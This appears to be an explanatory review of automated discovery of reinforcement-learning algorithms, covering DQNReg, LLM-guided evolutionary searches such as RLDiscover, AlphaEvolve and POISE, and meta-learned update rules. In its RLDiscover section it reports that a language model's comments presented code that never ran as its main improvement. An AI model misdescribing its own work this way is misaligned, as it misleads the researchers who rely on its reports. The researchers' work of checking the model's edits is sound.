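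In the blog post, Co-Reyes and colleagues interpret this as a constraint that pushes Q-values down if they become too large and then returns to the usual loss. The algebra supports only part of this interpretation, because the special rule applies only when a prediction is too high by less than 1. A prediction that is too high by 3 gets the ordinary squared error, plus the second push if γM² is below 3. When a prediction is too high by 0.1, DQNClipped pushes it down five times as hard as DQN does (1 against 0.2). At 0.5 the two push equally hard, and at 0.9 DQNClipped pushes less.

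This asymmetry biases the estimates downward when targets are noisy. Suppose that the target for some action is +0.4 or −0.4 with equal chance, and that the second maximum stays inactive. DQN's estimate settles at the average, 0. Under DQNClipped, an estimate q between the two targets has a gradient of 2(q − 0.4) when the target is +0.4 and a gradient of 1 when it is −0.4. These gradients cancel when 2(q − 0.4) + 1 = 0, so the estimate settles at q = −0.1. This downward bias works against the upward bias of the max in DQN's target.

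However, the direction depends on the amount of noise. With targets of +0.6 and −0.6, the same calculation gives q = +0.1, which is above the average. Both new losses also depend on the scale of the rewards. If an environment multiplied all its rewards by 100, most overshoots would fall outside DQNClipped's special range, and DQNReg's penalty of 0.05 would be too small to matter.

### How did the new losses do in tests?

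Co-Reyes and colleagues compared both losses with DQN and Double DQN over 10 random seeds per environment, using the same network size and learning rate throughout. The new losses roughly matched the older algorithms on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm). They beat DQN on MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill.

The differences were much larger on MiniGrid, where DQNReg matched or beat the older algorithms on almost every task and varied less between seeds. On three held-out environments, it solved the task while other methods earned no reward. One of these, DoorKey-6x6, is only a larger version of a training environment. The other two, SimpleCrossing (walking around walls) and Unlock (opening a door), are better evidence that the loss carries over to new tasks.

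Atari games were a bigger jump, because the agent learns from images and the search had used none. Co-Reyes and colleagues did not tune DQNReg for Atari, and it had the highest score in all four games they reported:

| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |
| Asteroids | 2,390 | 2,098 | 735 | 1,365 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 88 |
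| Bowling | 80.5 | 40.1 | 68.1 | 50.4 |

This is weaker evidence than the MiniGrid results. Co-Reyes and colleagues ran only DQNReg themselves and copied the other three columns from earlier papers, so any effect of different code, settings or length of training looks like a difference between algorithms. They tested each agent after every million training steps and reported the best snapshot, which raises the score by selecting lucky snapshots and hides any later decline. Their paper gives the number of test episodes as 200 in one place and 100 in another, and the table omits the spread between seeds.

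DQNReg's 48% lead over the next best algorithm on Road Runner is too large for noisy testing alone to explain. But four games are a small sample, and researchers have since tested other learned update rules on many more. The results are a success for the method because they show that a loss found on tiny grid worlds can train a competent Atari agent, but they don't establish that DQNReg is better than DQN on Atari in general.

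### Two human-designed relatives

Co-Reyes and colleagues point out that researchers were exploring similar ideas by hand at the time, and name two algorithms from 2020. The first, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds this term to the squared error:

log Σ exp Q(s, a') − Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all actions a' in the state, while a is the action taken. CQL and DQNReg both add a simple term to DQN's loss, but the terms have opposite effects on the Q-value of the action taken. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and the agent took the first, CQL's term raises the first value and lowers the second, each with a gradient of about 0.27 in size. DQNReg's term lowers the first with a gradient of 0.1 and leaves the second alone. CQL keeps an agent close to the behavior in its data, which is useful when the agent has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't check its estimates by acting,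 whereas DQNReg makes the recorded actions less attractive. Co-Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods work in different directions.

Munchausen DQN, the second related algorithm, is more similar to DQNReg. It adds the scaled logarithm of the policy's probability for the chosen action to the reward. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this term also penalizes each step, but by an amount that depends on the action's probability. Before scaling, the penalty is 0.1 for an action that the policy picks with probability 0.9 and 2.3 for one it picks with probability 0.1. DQNReg penalizes both equally, so it does not favor the actions that the agent already prefers.

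### Less overestimation, or more exploration?

Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower Q-values. They compared each algorithm's estimate for one action in the starting state with the correct value, which they calculated from a hand-designed optimal policy. DQN often overestimated it. Double DQN started too low and then converged on the correct value, and DQNClipped behaved similarly but started slightly lower. DQNReg never reached the correct value and ended up far below it.

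That last result would occur even if DQN had no bias. DQNReg's estimates move toward the correct values for an environment with lower rewards, so they must end up too low for the original rewards. Lowering every value by the same amount also doesn't correct DQN's bias, because the max still picks the largest overestimate.

The charge could also help by making the agent explore. Suppose an agent in cell 2 of the column has all its entries at zero and tries moving up, which earns nothing. Under DQN, the entry for "up" stays at 0, equal to the entry for "down". Under DQNReg, the target is −0.05, so with a step size of one half the entry for "up" drops to −0.025. "Down", which the agent hasn't tried, now has the higher value, so the agent picks it next. Each action that earns nothing loses a little value, so the agent keeps turning to actions it hasn't tried.

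This effect has long been known in small tabular problems. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, recount a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning with starting values of zero. If the only reward is at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If each step instead carries a penalty of 1, learning time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Sowerby and colleagues confirmed the advantage of step penalties on a chain of 60 states. Similarly, in an example from *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), starting values of zero are pessimistic when only the goal is rewarded but optimistic once the rewards are modified, and this optimism, rather than the agent's random actions, makes learning fast.

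Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) ran the closest published test with neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. They argue that adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to keeping the rewards and changing the network's starting estimates by −b/(1 − γ). For DQNReg, with b = −0.05 and γ = 0.99, that is like starting every estimate 5 too high. DQN with 0.5 subtracted from each reward beat plain DQN on MountainCar and four MiniGrid tasks over 10 runs. Though Sun and colleagues were not testing DQNReg, their result partially replicates it, with a penalty ten times as large. When they varied the size of a maze, the penalty helped in large mazes but made no difference in small ones, which random actions were enough to solve.

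The tests of DQNReg show a similar pattern, with large gains on MiniGrid, where rewards are rare, and ties on CartPole and LunarLander, where they are frequent. Its gain on MountainCar fits less well. The usual version of MountainCar already gives a penalty of 1 at every step, which DQNReg would only raise to 1.05. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) found that with such a penalty, exploration no longer limits learning, even on an enlarged MountainCar. If Co-Reyes and colleagues kept the usual rewards, extra exploration can hardly explain the gain on MountainCar.

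It also cannot easily explain the last loss in the table of search scores, δ² − (0.1Q − Y)². The gradient of this loss is 1.98Q − 1.8Y, so the prediction settles at 0.91 times the target. When the estimates and rewards are all zero, the loss leaves the estimates at zero and does not push the agent towards untried actions. It still scored 3.898, nearly as much as DQNReg. Multiplying the targets by 0.91 lowers positive Q-values, which supports the explanation by Co-Reyes and colleagues. It also lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9.

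These two losses also make good and bad actions easier to tell apart, which could matter. Suppose the goal is ten steps away, a detour wastes two steps, and γ = 0.99. The correct Q-values of the direct move and the detour then differ by 0.018 under DQN, 0.067 under the loss with shrunken targets, and 0.108 under DQNReg. A network with errors of around 0.05 would often confuse the two moves under DQN, but less often under the other two losses. Sowerby and colleagues recommend choosing rewards that widen this gap, for the same reason.

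A penalty per step can also change which behavior is best. Sun and colleagues state that a constant shift in reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but their proof assumes a task that never ends. In some MiniGrid tasks, touching lava ends the episode with no reward. Under DQNReg's penalty, with γ = 0.99, stepping into lava has a value of −0.05 and reaching a goal 20 steps away has a value of −0.08, so the agent should choose the lava. The grids in the 2021 tests were mostly small enough to avoid this problem.

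One experiment would separate exploration from the other explanations by recording every step a plain DQN agent takes during training, then training two new networks on that record, one with DQN's loss and one with DQNReg's. Neither network would choose any actions until the final test. If DQNReg's network still produced the better policy, its advantage would lie in how it learns from experience, and if the advantage disappeared, it would lie in the experience that DQNReg agents collect. A second experiment could add 5 to all of a plain DQN agent's Q-value estimates at the start of training. That agent would explore much like a DQNReg agent but end up with correct Q-values, so if it did equally well, low Q-values would not be needed.

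Sun and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the first one, using simulated robots and two algorithms designed for fixed data, one of them CQL. Subtracting a constant from the rewards worsened the results, and adding one improved them. This counts against the idea that DQNReg's penalty improves learning from the same data, and supports exploration as the main source of its gains on MiniGrid. But the tasks, algorithms and shift sizes differed from DQNReg's, so we can't rule out the other explanations until someone runs the test on DQNReg itself.

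## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

The 2021 search could rely on random mutations because its typed search language ruled out many meaningless programs and the rest of the training procedure stayed fixed. A search over whole training programs has neither protection. A random change to an ordinary Python program usually stops it from running, and even if the program still runs, the change may break another part of it.

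Suppose a useful mutation would give the agent a second network that predicts the next state. The program has to create the network, compute its prediction error, add that error to the loss and pass the network's parameters to the optimizer. If it skips any of these steps, the new network does nothing or the program crashes. If random edits had one chance in 100 of getting each step right, they would get all four right once in 100 million attempts. Spare nodes let such changes build up gradually in the 2021 search, but that takes many generations, and whole training programs take too much compute to test that often.

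A large language model can write all four steps in one edit. Its training data include papers and open-source code in which people made similar changes, so its edits usually run and often follow an idea that worked elsewhere. In LLM-guided evolution, the computer sends the model a parent program, usually with its scores, and asks for a better version. The rest of the outer loop stays the same. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* that unguided edits are unlikely to produce working training procedures because the parts depend closely on each other, but they did not run a search with random edits to measure how often these fail.

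Using a language model as the mutation operator goes back to *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman and colleagues, 2022). Google DeepMind's FunSearch then used the idea to find new mathematical constructions. In 2024, Lu and colleagues applied it to the losses that train language models on human preferences, recorded as which of two answers a person liked better. Their best loss, DiscoPOP, blends two known losses, logistic and exponential, in proportions that depend on how strongly the model already favors the preferred answer. Like DQNReg, it is a single formula inside a training procedure that people designed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in 2025, extended the method to larger programs, including code used to train Google's Gemini models.

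### Complete update rules without value functions

Sygkounas and colleagues let the language model write the entire update rule. They kept the policy network (two layers of 256 units), the optimizer and the number of training steps fixed. To see whether something unfamiliar would emerge, they also banned the core of DQN, PPO and SAC: actor-critic structure, temporal-difference errors, and bootstrapped targets, which, like Y, contain the agent's own estimate of later reward.

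Each candidate trained on five environments with five random seeds each, which makes 25 training runs. For environment i, the computer took the highest evaluation return that each run ever reached, averaged these over the seeds to get R_i, and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

F_i = (R_i − L_i) / (U_i − L_i), cut off at 0 and 1

L_i and U_i are low and high reference returns, and fitness is the average of the five F_i. Unlike the 2021 score, this score gives full credit to an algorithm that reaches a high return once and then loses everything it learned.

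The population is divided into separate groups called islands. A new program replaces the worst member of its island if its fitness is at least the island's average. A good program can therefore stay indefinitely, as in MetaPG. The main protection against keeping a program that scored well by luck is the use of five seeds per environment.

About two thirds of new programs (65%) come from mutation, in which the language model rewrites one major part of a parent after seeing its training records and error messages. The other 35% come from crossover, in which the model combines two parents. The computer picks the first parent f₁ with a probability proportional to exp(τF(f₁)), where τ sets how strongly it favors high fitness. For the second parent f₂ it puts this score in place of F:

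S(f₂) = αF(f₂) + (1 − α) d(f₁, f₂)

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one program's loss code into the other's, scaled between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a near-copy of the first parent with a fitness of 0.65 and a distance of 0.05 scores 0.35. A weaker but very different program, with a fitness of 0.45 and a distance of 0.7, scores 0.575, so the computer is more likely to choose it. Without the distance term, crossover would often combine a program with a slightly edited copy of itself. The measure is crude, because renaming every variable would make two identical rules look different.

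Combining fitness and structure worked better than using either alone. The best fitness fell to about 0.50 when α was 0 and about 0.56 when α was 1. Sygkounas and colleagues describe α = 1 as putting full weight on structure, but in their formula it puts all the weight on fitness.

Each search ran for 10 generations, with 24 new programs per island per generation. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics processors, so each search used about 1,200 GPU-hours. The team ran two searches with each of two language models. The best fitness ended between 0.65 and 0.69 with GPT-5.2, and between 0.37 and 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus. Two searches per model are too few to rank the models, but the gap between them is much larger than the difference between repeated searches, so the choice of model seems to have had a large effect on the results.

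The best rule from each GPT-5.2 search was tested further. One, CG-FPD, trains a network to predict what will happen after each action. It simulates many short sequences of actions, scores them by predicted reward, concentrates on the better ones, and trains the policy to copy the first action of the best sequences. The other, DF-CWP-CP, also simulates short sequences but adjusts the policy directly by computing gradients through the predictions, giving less weight to those it scores as unreliable.

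Sygkounas and colleagues compared both with PPO, SAC, DQN and A2C (an older actor-critic method). The table gives the mean of the best returns over five seeds:

| Environment | Used in search? | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | yes | 500 (several) | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | yes | 250.1 (DQN) | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| MountainCar | yes | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
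| Acrobot | yes | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | no | −2.05 (SAC) | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | no | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | no | 1,000 (several) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | no | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | no | −25.5 (PPO, SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

An evolved rule came first in three environments, tied in two and lost in five. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, both simulated running robots, SAC scored at least twice as high as either evolved rule.

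The comparison also favoured the evolved rules. After the search, a language model proposed a range for every constant in each rule, and Sygkounas and colleagues tried random values within those ranges and kept the best. They describe no such tuning for the standard algorithms. They report each environment's result after this tuning, so the five environments outside the search probably influenced the constants and were not fully held out. Learning with both rules was often unstable, and the table lists the peak of each run. The evolved rules still lost in half of the environments, which is a modest result given these advantages. It is notable, though, that rules without any estimate of long-term value can train agents to balance poles, land spacecraft and swim.

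The bans did not lead to a new principle of learning. Planning with a learned model of the environment is an established approach, and Sygkounas and colleagues conclude that their search recombined existing mechanisms, which they attribute partly to the limits of the language model. The first prompt banned cross-entropy methods, which repeatedly sample options and narrow in on the best, but CG-FPD's planner still uses one.

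The team also tested adding a banned component, an estimate of long-term value, to CG-FPD's planner. Peak returns fell in all three environments they tested (from 241 to 195 on LunarLander), though results varied less between seeds. This is only weak evidence that value estimates aren't useful to CG-FPD, because the rest of the rule had evolved to work without them.

### RLDiscover: five editable parts and a cheap first test

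A search can instead start from a working algorithm and let the language model edit only certain parts. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, did this with SAC, PPO and DQN. They divided each into five Python functions:

| Function | What it controls | Most common change in the 17 winning SAC programs |
|---|---|---|
| Observation encoding | how the agent's inputs enter the network | logarithmic compression of large values (11) |
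| Value target | the target Y | a changing blend of two Q-values (12) |
| Critic loss | how errors in Q-values turn into updates | a loss that limits the effect of large errors (16) |
| Policy loss | how the policy changes | varied, and close to standard in at least four |
| Exploration bonus | extra reward for exploring | varied, often fading during training |

The search first edits one function at a time. To choose which, it uses a rule for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. The rule picks the function k with the highest value of

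r_k + c √(ln t / n_k)

where r_k is the average gain from past edits to that function, n_k is the number of batches spent on it, and t is the number of batches so far. The second term favors functions that the search has seldom tried. Its weight c starts near √2 and shrinks as t grows. After each choice, the language model writes 10 versions of the function. The search stops editing a function when several batches in a row bring gains below 2%.

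With a budget of 240 programs there are at most 24 batches, so the rule has little time to learn. After 10 batches, c is about 0.82, and the search picks a function tried in three batches over one tried in two only if the first has an average gain at least 16 percentage points higher. Unless one function produces very large gains, the search mostly cycles through the functions.

The search then merges the best version of each function, keeping each change only if fitness does not fall. In the second phase, the language model can edit any combination of functions at once. After each round, it also writes short notes on what distinguished the best programs, and these notes are included in later prompts. Random mutation has no equivalent; in the 2021 search, a failed mutation did not influence the next one.

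Li, Ge and colleagues tested whether this structure helps, using eight combinations of task and algorithm. Average fitness fell from 0.731 to 0.704 when they skipped the one-at-a-time phase, and to 0.687 when every edit rewrote the whole program, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The saving in compute is clearer. Each candidate goes through up to three stages of training, and most stop after the first. On six simulated walking and running tasks with SAC, an average search looked like this:

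| Stage | Training steps | Random seeds | Programs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2 | about 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 million | 3 | 5 | 29 |

A program reaches the second stage if it is the best of its round or beats the first-stage score of the current second-stage leader. With this filter, the search takes about 87 GPU-hours in total. Full training takes about 5.8 GPU-hours per program, so training all 230 fully would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, or 15 times as much.

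Like the CartPole hurdle in 2021, this staged evaluation rejects algorithms that start slowly but end well, as Li, Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They found a correlation of 0.80 between second-stage and final scores. The correlation for the first stage was 0.73, but much of that came from differences between tasks, which are not evidence that the stage ranks programs correctly within one task.

The evolved program beat its starting algorithm on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 40% for SAC (17 tasks), 84% for PPO (5 tasks) and 32% for DQN (4 tasks). The largest gain was on a task where a robot arm pushes an object. The return rose 363-fold, from 5 to 1,825, but the second figure is an average of three random seeds that scored 240, 776 and 4,459. Weak starting programs explain part of the gains. On HalfCheetah, evolution raised the return of the team's own SAC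 from 5,094 to 9,054, while CleanRL, a public implementation of SAC, scored 11,002 without any evolution. When the team restarted nine searches from stronger implementations, the median gain was 2.6%.

Unlike the 2021 search, which looked for one loss that worked across several environments, RLDiscover ran a separate search for every task, and some of the winning programs are specific to their task. All five programs for robot-arm tasks computed features such as distances and directions from the raw observations and added rewards for making progress. An engineer might supply this kind of task knowledge, and it would be useless in an Atari game.

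Other changes carried over better. The team tested each of four winners from walking and running tasks on eight other such tasks. Two improved on the standard algorithm in seven of the eight, and one did so in six. The fourth, whose behavior changed at fixed step numbers, improved on it in only two. The team recommends schedules based on the fraction of training completed, which adjust to training runs of any length.

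### The loss that kept coming back

Replacing the squared error in the critic was the most consistent change. It appeared in 16 of 17 winning SAC programs, all five PPO programs and three of four DQN programs. With squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so one wildly wrong target can undo many good updates. A robust loss such as the Huber loss behaves like squared error up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. With the usual threshold of 1, errors of 1, 10 and 100 all produce gradients of the same size. Nine of the SAC programs set the threshold from recent errors, so it adapts to the scale of each task.

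Li, Ge and colleagues treat the recurrence as evidence that independent searches converge on reusable mechanisms. But their searches share a language model whose training data surely included the Huber loss. If the model proposes the Huber loss often, it will appear in many winners even if it helps only a little. MetaPG's arctangent loss is better evidence of convergence, because it also limits the effect of large errors and came from random mutations that did not draw on the literature. The similar results from two such different methods suggest that squared error is a weak point of SAC's critic.

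The language model's explanations of its own edits were less reliable than the edits. All four DQN programs contained code that training never ran, such as formulas for combining two Q-networks when DQN trains only one. In three of them, the model's comments presented this unused code as the main improvement. Li, Ge and colleagues found this by reading the code and checking which lines ran.

### Evolved algorithms for games, and their simpler versions

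In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (February 2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, to evolve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. They measured each algorithm by its exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the others keep their strategies. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching. The games were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly and the algorithms involved no chance, so an algorithm could not score well by luck, as it can in most searches for learning algorithms.

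The first search started from a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). At each decision point, CFR tracks the regret of every action, which is a running total of how much better that action would have done than the strategy in use. It then plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. After many iterations, it outputs the average of all the strategies it has used. The language model could rewrite the rules for adding up regrets, turning them into a strategy, and averaging the strategies.

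The search trained on four games and produced VAD-CFR. Li, Schultz and colleagues compared it with seven human-designed algorithms on those four games and 14 others. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 and was in the top three on the rest. Its code is long. The algorithm tracks how much regrets fluctuate, adjusts several constants accordingly, increases positive regrets by 10%, and weights the average by a product of three factors.

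To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time. They report the results as logarithms, which convert into these typical ratios:

| Change to VAD-CFR | Exploitability on training games | Exploitability on test games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tracking of fluctuations | 7 times higher | 7% higher |
| Remove the 10% increase | 9 times higher | 60% higher |
| Remove prediction of the next regrets | 10 million times higher | 8 times higher |
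| Treat positive and negative regrets alike | 16,000 times higher | 12 times higher |
| Average from the first iteration | 180,000 times higher | 100 times higher |
| Keep only the last three features (WOP-CFR) | 6 times higher | 24% lower |

The first two features helped a lot on the four games used in the search but much less elsewhere, so the team kept only the other three and called the result WOP-CFR. It fits into a few lines of code. It discounts negative regrets quickly, uses a prediction of the next regrets when choosing a strategy, and leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. On the test games, it beat the algorithm it came from.

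The 24% improvement may be somewhat optimistic, because the team looked at test-game results when deciding what to remove. The search may also have fitted the delay of 500 to the length of the tests, which all ran for 1,000 iterations. The results don't show that 500 would suit a run of 10,000.

The second search concerned policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which build up a collection of strategies for each player. Each round, PSRO chooses a mixture of the existing strategies and adds the best reply to that mixture. The evolved version, SHOR-PSRO, used different rules for choosing the mixture during training and evaluation, along with several schedules that changed over time. Li, Schultz and colleagues replaced these rules and schedules with PM-PSRO, which uses one rule for both training and evaluation. The rule subtracts the average payoff from each strategy's payoff and treats the difference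 as regret. PM-PSRO's exploitability was about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's on test games and 9% higher on training games. The change is in the same direction as for CFR, but smaller.

In both cases, the search added complexity that helped mainly on the training problems. A model asked to improve a program tends to add to it, and selection keeps any addition that raises the training score. Only one in five of the team's CFR prompts asked the model to focus on simplifying the code. The researchers conclude that such a search is most useful for proposing mechanisms that people then test and simplify. They ran only one search for each kind of algorithm, so nobody knows whether another search would produce an algorithm with the same core.

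### POISE: algorithms that train language models

Language models also learn by reinforcement learning, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, used a language model to search for better ways to do it. Their system, POISE, starts from GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO. For each mathematics problem, the model in training writes a group of answers, here eight, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

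A = (r − μ) / σ

A is the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, then μ = 0.125 and σ = 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

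POISE keeps an archive of every algorithm it has tried, with its code, its results and a written diagnosis of what went right or wrong. Gemini 3 Pro receives a parent algorithm from this archive, some contrasting examples and ideas from published papers. It then writes several proposals for a new algorithm, ranks them and implements the best. Quick checks catch faulty code before full training, which uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 5,000 mathematics problems and eight A100 GPUs.

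Xia and colleagues tested 63 variants of GRPO. GRPO scored 47.8 points overall, 24 of the variants scored higher, and only five scored below 40. The clearest sign in these studies of what a language model contributes is that nearly all of its ideas produced a training procedure that worked, though most did not improve on GRPO.

The best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5 on a weighted average of six mathematics benchmarks. Its largest gain was on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is an increase from 8 solved problems to 13. Those five problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points of overall improvement, because each year's AIME has a weight of 0.2 in the average. Scores on the three benchmarks with only one attempt per problem changed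 by +1.2, −0.4 and −0.1 points. The overall score also guided the search, so it isn't a held-out result.

One of the two mechanisms that Xia and colleagues highlight is hard to distinguish from GRPO. They call it analytic-variance scaling, and it divides by

√(mean of r² − μ²)

This equals the group's standard deviation by a standard identity, and GRPO already uses that. The new formula differs only in setting a minimum on the divisor. With rewards of 0 and 1 and eight answers, σ is either zero or at least 0.33, so a small minimum would change nothing. The variant's parent had scaled rewards across the whole batch and scored 44.2, so the new formula largely restored the per-group scaling that the parent had removed. The new variant scored 50.9, higher than both its parent and GRPO, but it also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker push towards varied output. Xia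 and colleagues caution that the gain should be attributed to all the changes together.

The other mechanism, validity masking, addresses the problem that training can encourage wrong answers when other answers in the group have an invalid format. Suppose four answers have an invalid format and earn −1, while four are properly formatted but wrong and earn 0. The group's mean is −0.5, so the properly formatted wrong answers get an advantage of +1. Validity masking computes the mean from the properly formatted answers only and gives the invalid ones a fixed penalty.

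The archive also provides evidence about how strongly a search should favor its current best programs. POISE chose three parents in each of 21 rounds. In 10 of those rounds, the parent with the highest score had the strongest descendant, compared with the 7 expected if scores were unrelated to later results. The lineage of VM-AV-GRPO included the parent that scored 44.2 points, which a search that kept only improvements would have dropped.

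The researchers could also steer the search with an instruction in ordinary language. When they told POISE to favor shorter answers without losing accuracy, it found a variant that cut the average answer length by 29% and scored 51.7. To get the same effect from random mutations, they would have to write a new fitness formula and let the search find which changes shorten answers.

### Hundreds of candidates instead of 20,000

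The new searches tested far fewer programs than the one in 2021:

| Search | Source of mutations | Candidates per search | Compute per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | random changes | about 20,000 | 21,600 CPU-hours |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus | 240 per island | about 1,200 GPU-hours |
| Li, Ge and colleagues | a language model they do not name | about 230 | about 87 GPU-hours |
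| Xia and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | not reported |

The hundredfold difference between RLDiscover's 230 candidates and the 20,000 in the 2021 search is a poor measure of relative efficiency, because the candidates were different in kind. RLDiscover's were edits to one algorithm for one task, and only five of them trained to the end. In 2021, each candidate had to work in several environments, though many stopped after CartPole. Many programs in the older search also beat DQN, so it didn't need 20,000 candidates to find an improvement.

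The table leaves out the work that went into the language model. Training it took vast amounts of compute, and its training data contain decades of research on which changes help, probably including the results of the 2021 search. When it proposes a Huber loss on the first attempt, it is drawing on searches people have already done. Anyone with access to such a model can therefore get good candidates easily, but the candidate count is a poor measure of how hard it would be to find something that isn't in the literature.

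A fair comparison would give random mutations and a language model the same starting algorithm, the same environments and the same total compute, and repeat each search several times. None of the four teams ran random mutations on its own problem, and none checked whether asking the language model for a few hundred separate programs would have done as well as evolution.

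## Can a neural network serve as the learning algorithm?

The searches described so far all return programs that people can read. The main alternative is to replace the program with a neural network that takes in an agent's experience and outputs the updates the agent should make. The outer loop then adjusts the network's weights instead of editing code. A small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the updates, so the outer loop can estimate which weight changes would improve the learning algorithm and make them. A failed mutation to a program, by contrast, shows only that one particular edit was bad. Researchers estimate the weight changes mainly with meta-gradients or evolution strategies.

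### Meta-gradients

A meta-gradient measures how a small change to the learning rule would affect the agent's return after it has learned. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used it to tune settings such as the discount factor while an agent trained. The calculation uses the chain rule:

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ' × dθ'/dη

Here η stands for the numbers that define the rule, θ' for the agent's parameters after an update, and J for the updated agent's expected return.

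In the column of cells, the agent's entry for moving down from cell 2 was 0.5, the best entry in cell 3 was 1, and the step size was one half. The new entry is 0.5 + 0.5(γ − 0.5) = 0.25 + 0.5γ, so raising γ by 0.01 raises the new entry by 0.005. Suppose the agent picks actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their entries, and its return rises by 2 per unit increase in this entry. The meta-gradient for γ is then 2 × 0.5 = 1. The same calculation applies when η is the weights of a neural network.

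A rule affects every update, so the chain gets longer as training goes on. If the agent makes the same move again, its entry becomes 0.125 + 0.75γ, and the second factor is 0.75 instead of 0.5. To compute the 0.75, the computer has to keep the details of both updates in memory. Real training involves many thousands of updates, so researchers usually follow the chain through only a short window of them. This biases the result, just as looking only at the second update here would give 0.5. Even a short window takes a lot of memory, because each agent update already contains a gradient, and the computer must take the gradient of that. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reorganized the calculation to cut memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25%.

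### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the chain altogether. The computer adds random changes to the network's weights, trains agents with each altered version, and shifts the weights towards the changes that gave higher returns. If φ is the list of weights and F is the average return after training, the estimated gradient is

(1/(nσ)) Σ F(φ + σε_i) ε_i, with the sum running over i = 1, …, n

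Each ε_i is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the changes. Suppose there is only one weight, and agents reach a return of 0.62 when the computer adds 0.1 to it and 0.58 when the computer subtracts 0.1. The estimated gradient is (0.62 − 0.58)/0.2 = 0.2, so the weight should go up. With many weights, the computer changes all of them at once and averages the estimates from many random lists.

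This method takes all of training into account, but each estimate requires many complete training runs. Goldie and colleagues cite *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) as evidence that evolution strategies often find better learning rules than meta-gradients.

Both methods suit graphics processors better than regularized evolution does. In evolution strategies, all candidates are the same network with different weights, so one processor can run many side by side. With meta-gradients, many agents learn under one shared rule, and the computer averages their gradients. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of agents per minute this way on simulated robots.

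### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) was the first attempt to learn a complete update rule this way. In earlier work, people had supplied Q-values and similar estimates, and the researchers wanted to know whether a network could find its own substitute for them. Their rule is called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

An LPG agent outputs a policy and 30 extra numbers for each state. These numbers have no predefined meaning. The LPG network processes a short stretch of experience backwards, from the last step to the first, and outputs how to adjust the policy and what the 30 numbers should have been. The numbers are useless at first and become useful only if the network learns both to set sensible targets for them and to use them when it adjusts the policy. The network receives only quantities such as rewards and the probability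 of the chosen action, not the agent's observations, so it can train agents in environments with different observations and actions.

The team trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds. LPG received 20 steps of experience at a time, while most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps. The agent therefore needed a way to anticipate rewards beyond the 20 steps, and the 30 numbers came to serve that purpose. In a test grid, some of them were large near rewards, and the large values spread to neighboring cells, as Q-values would. A small network could work out the true value of a state from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from a standard value estimate. It could also recover the values for smaller discount factors, which a single standard estimate can't provide.

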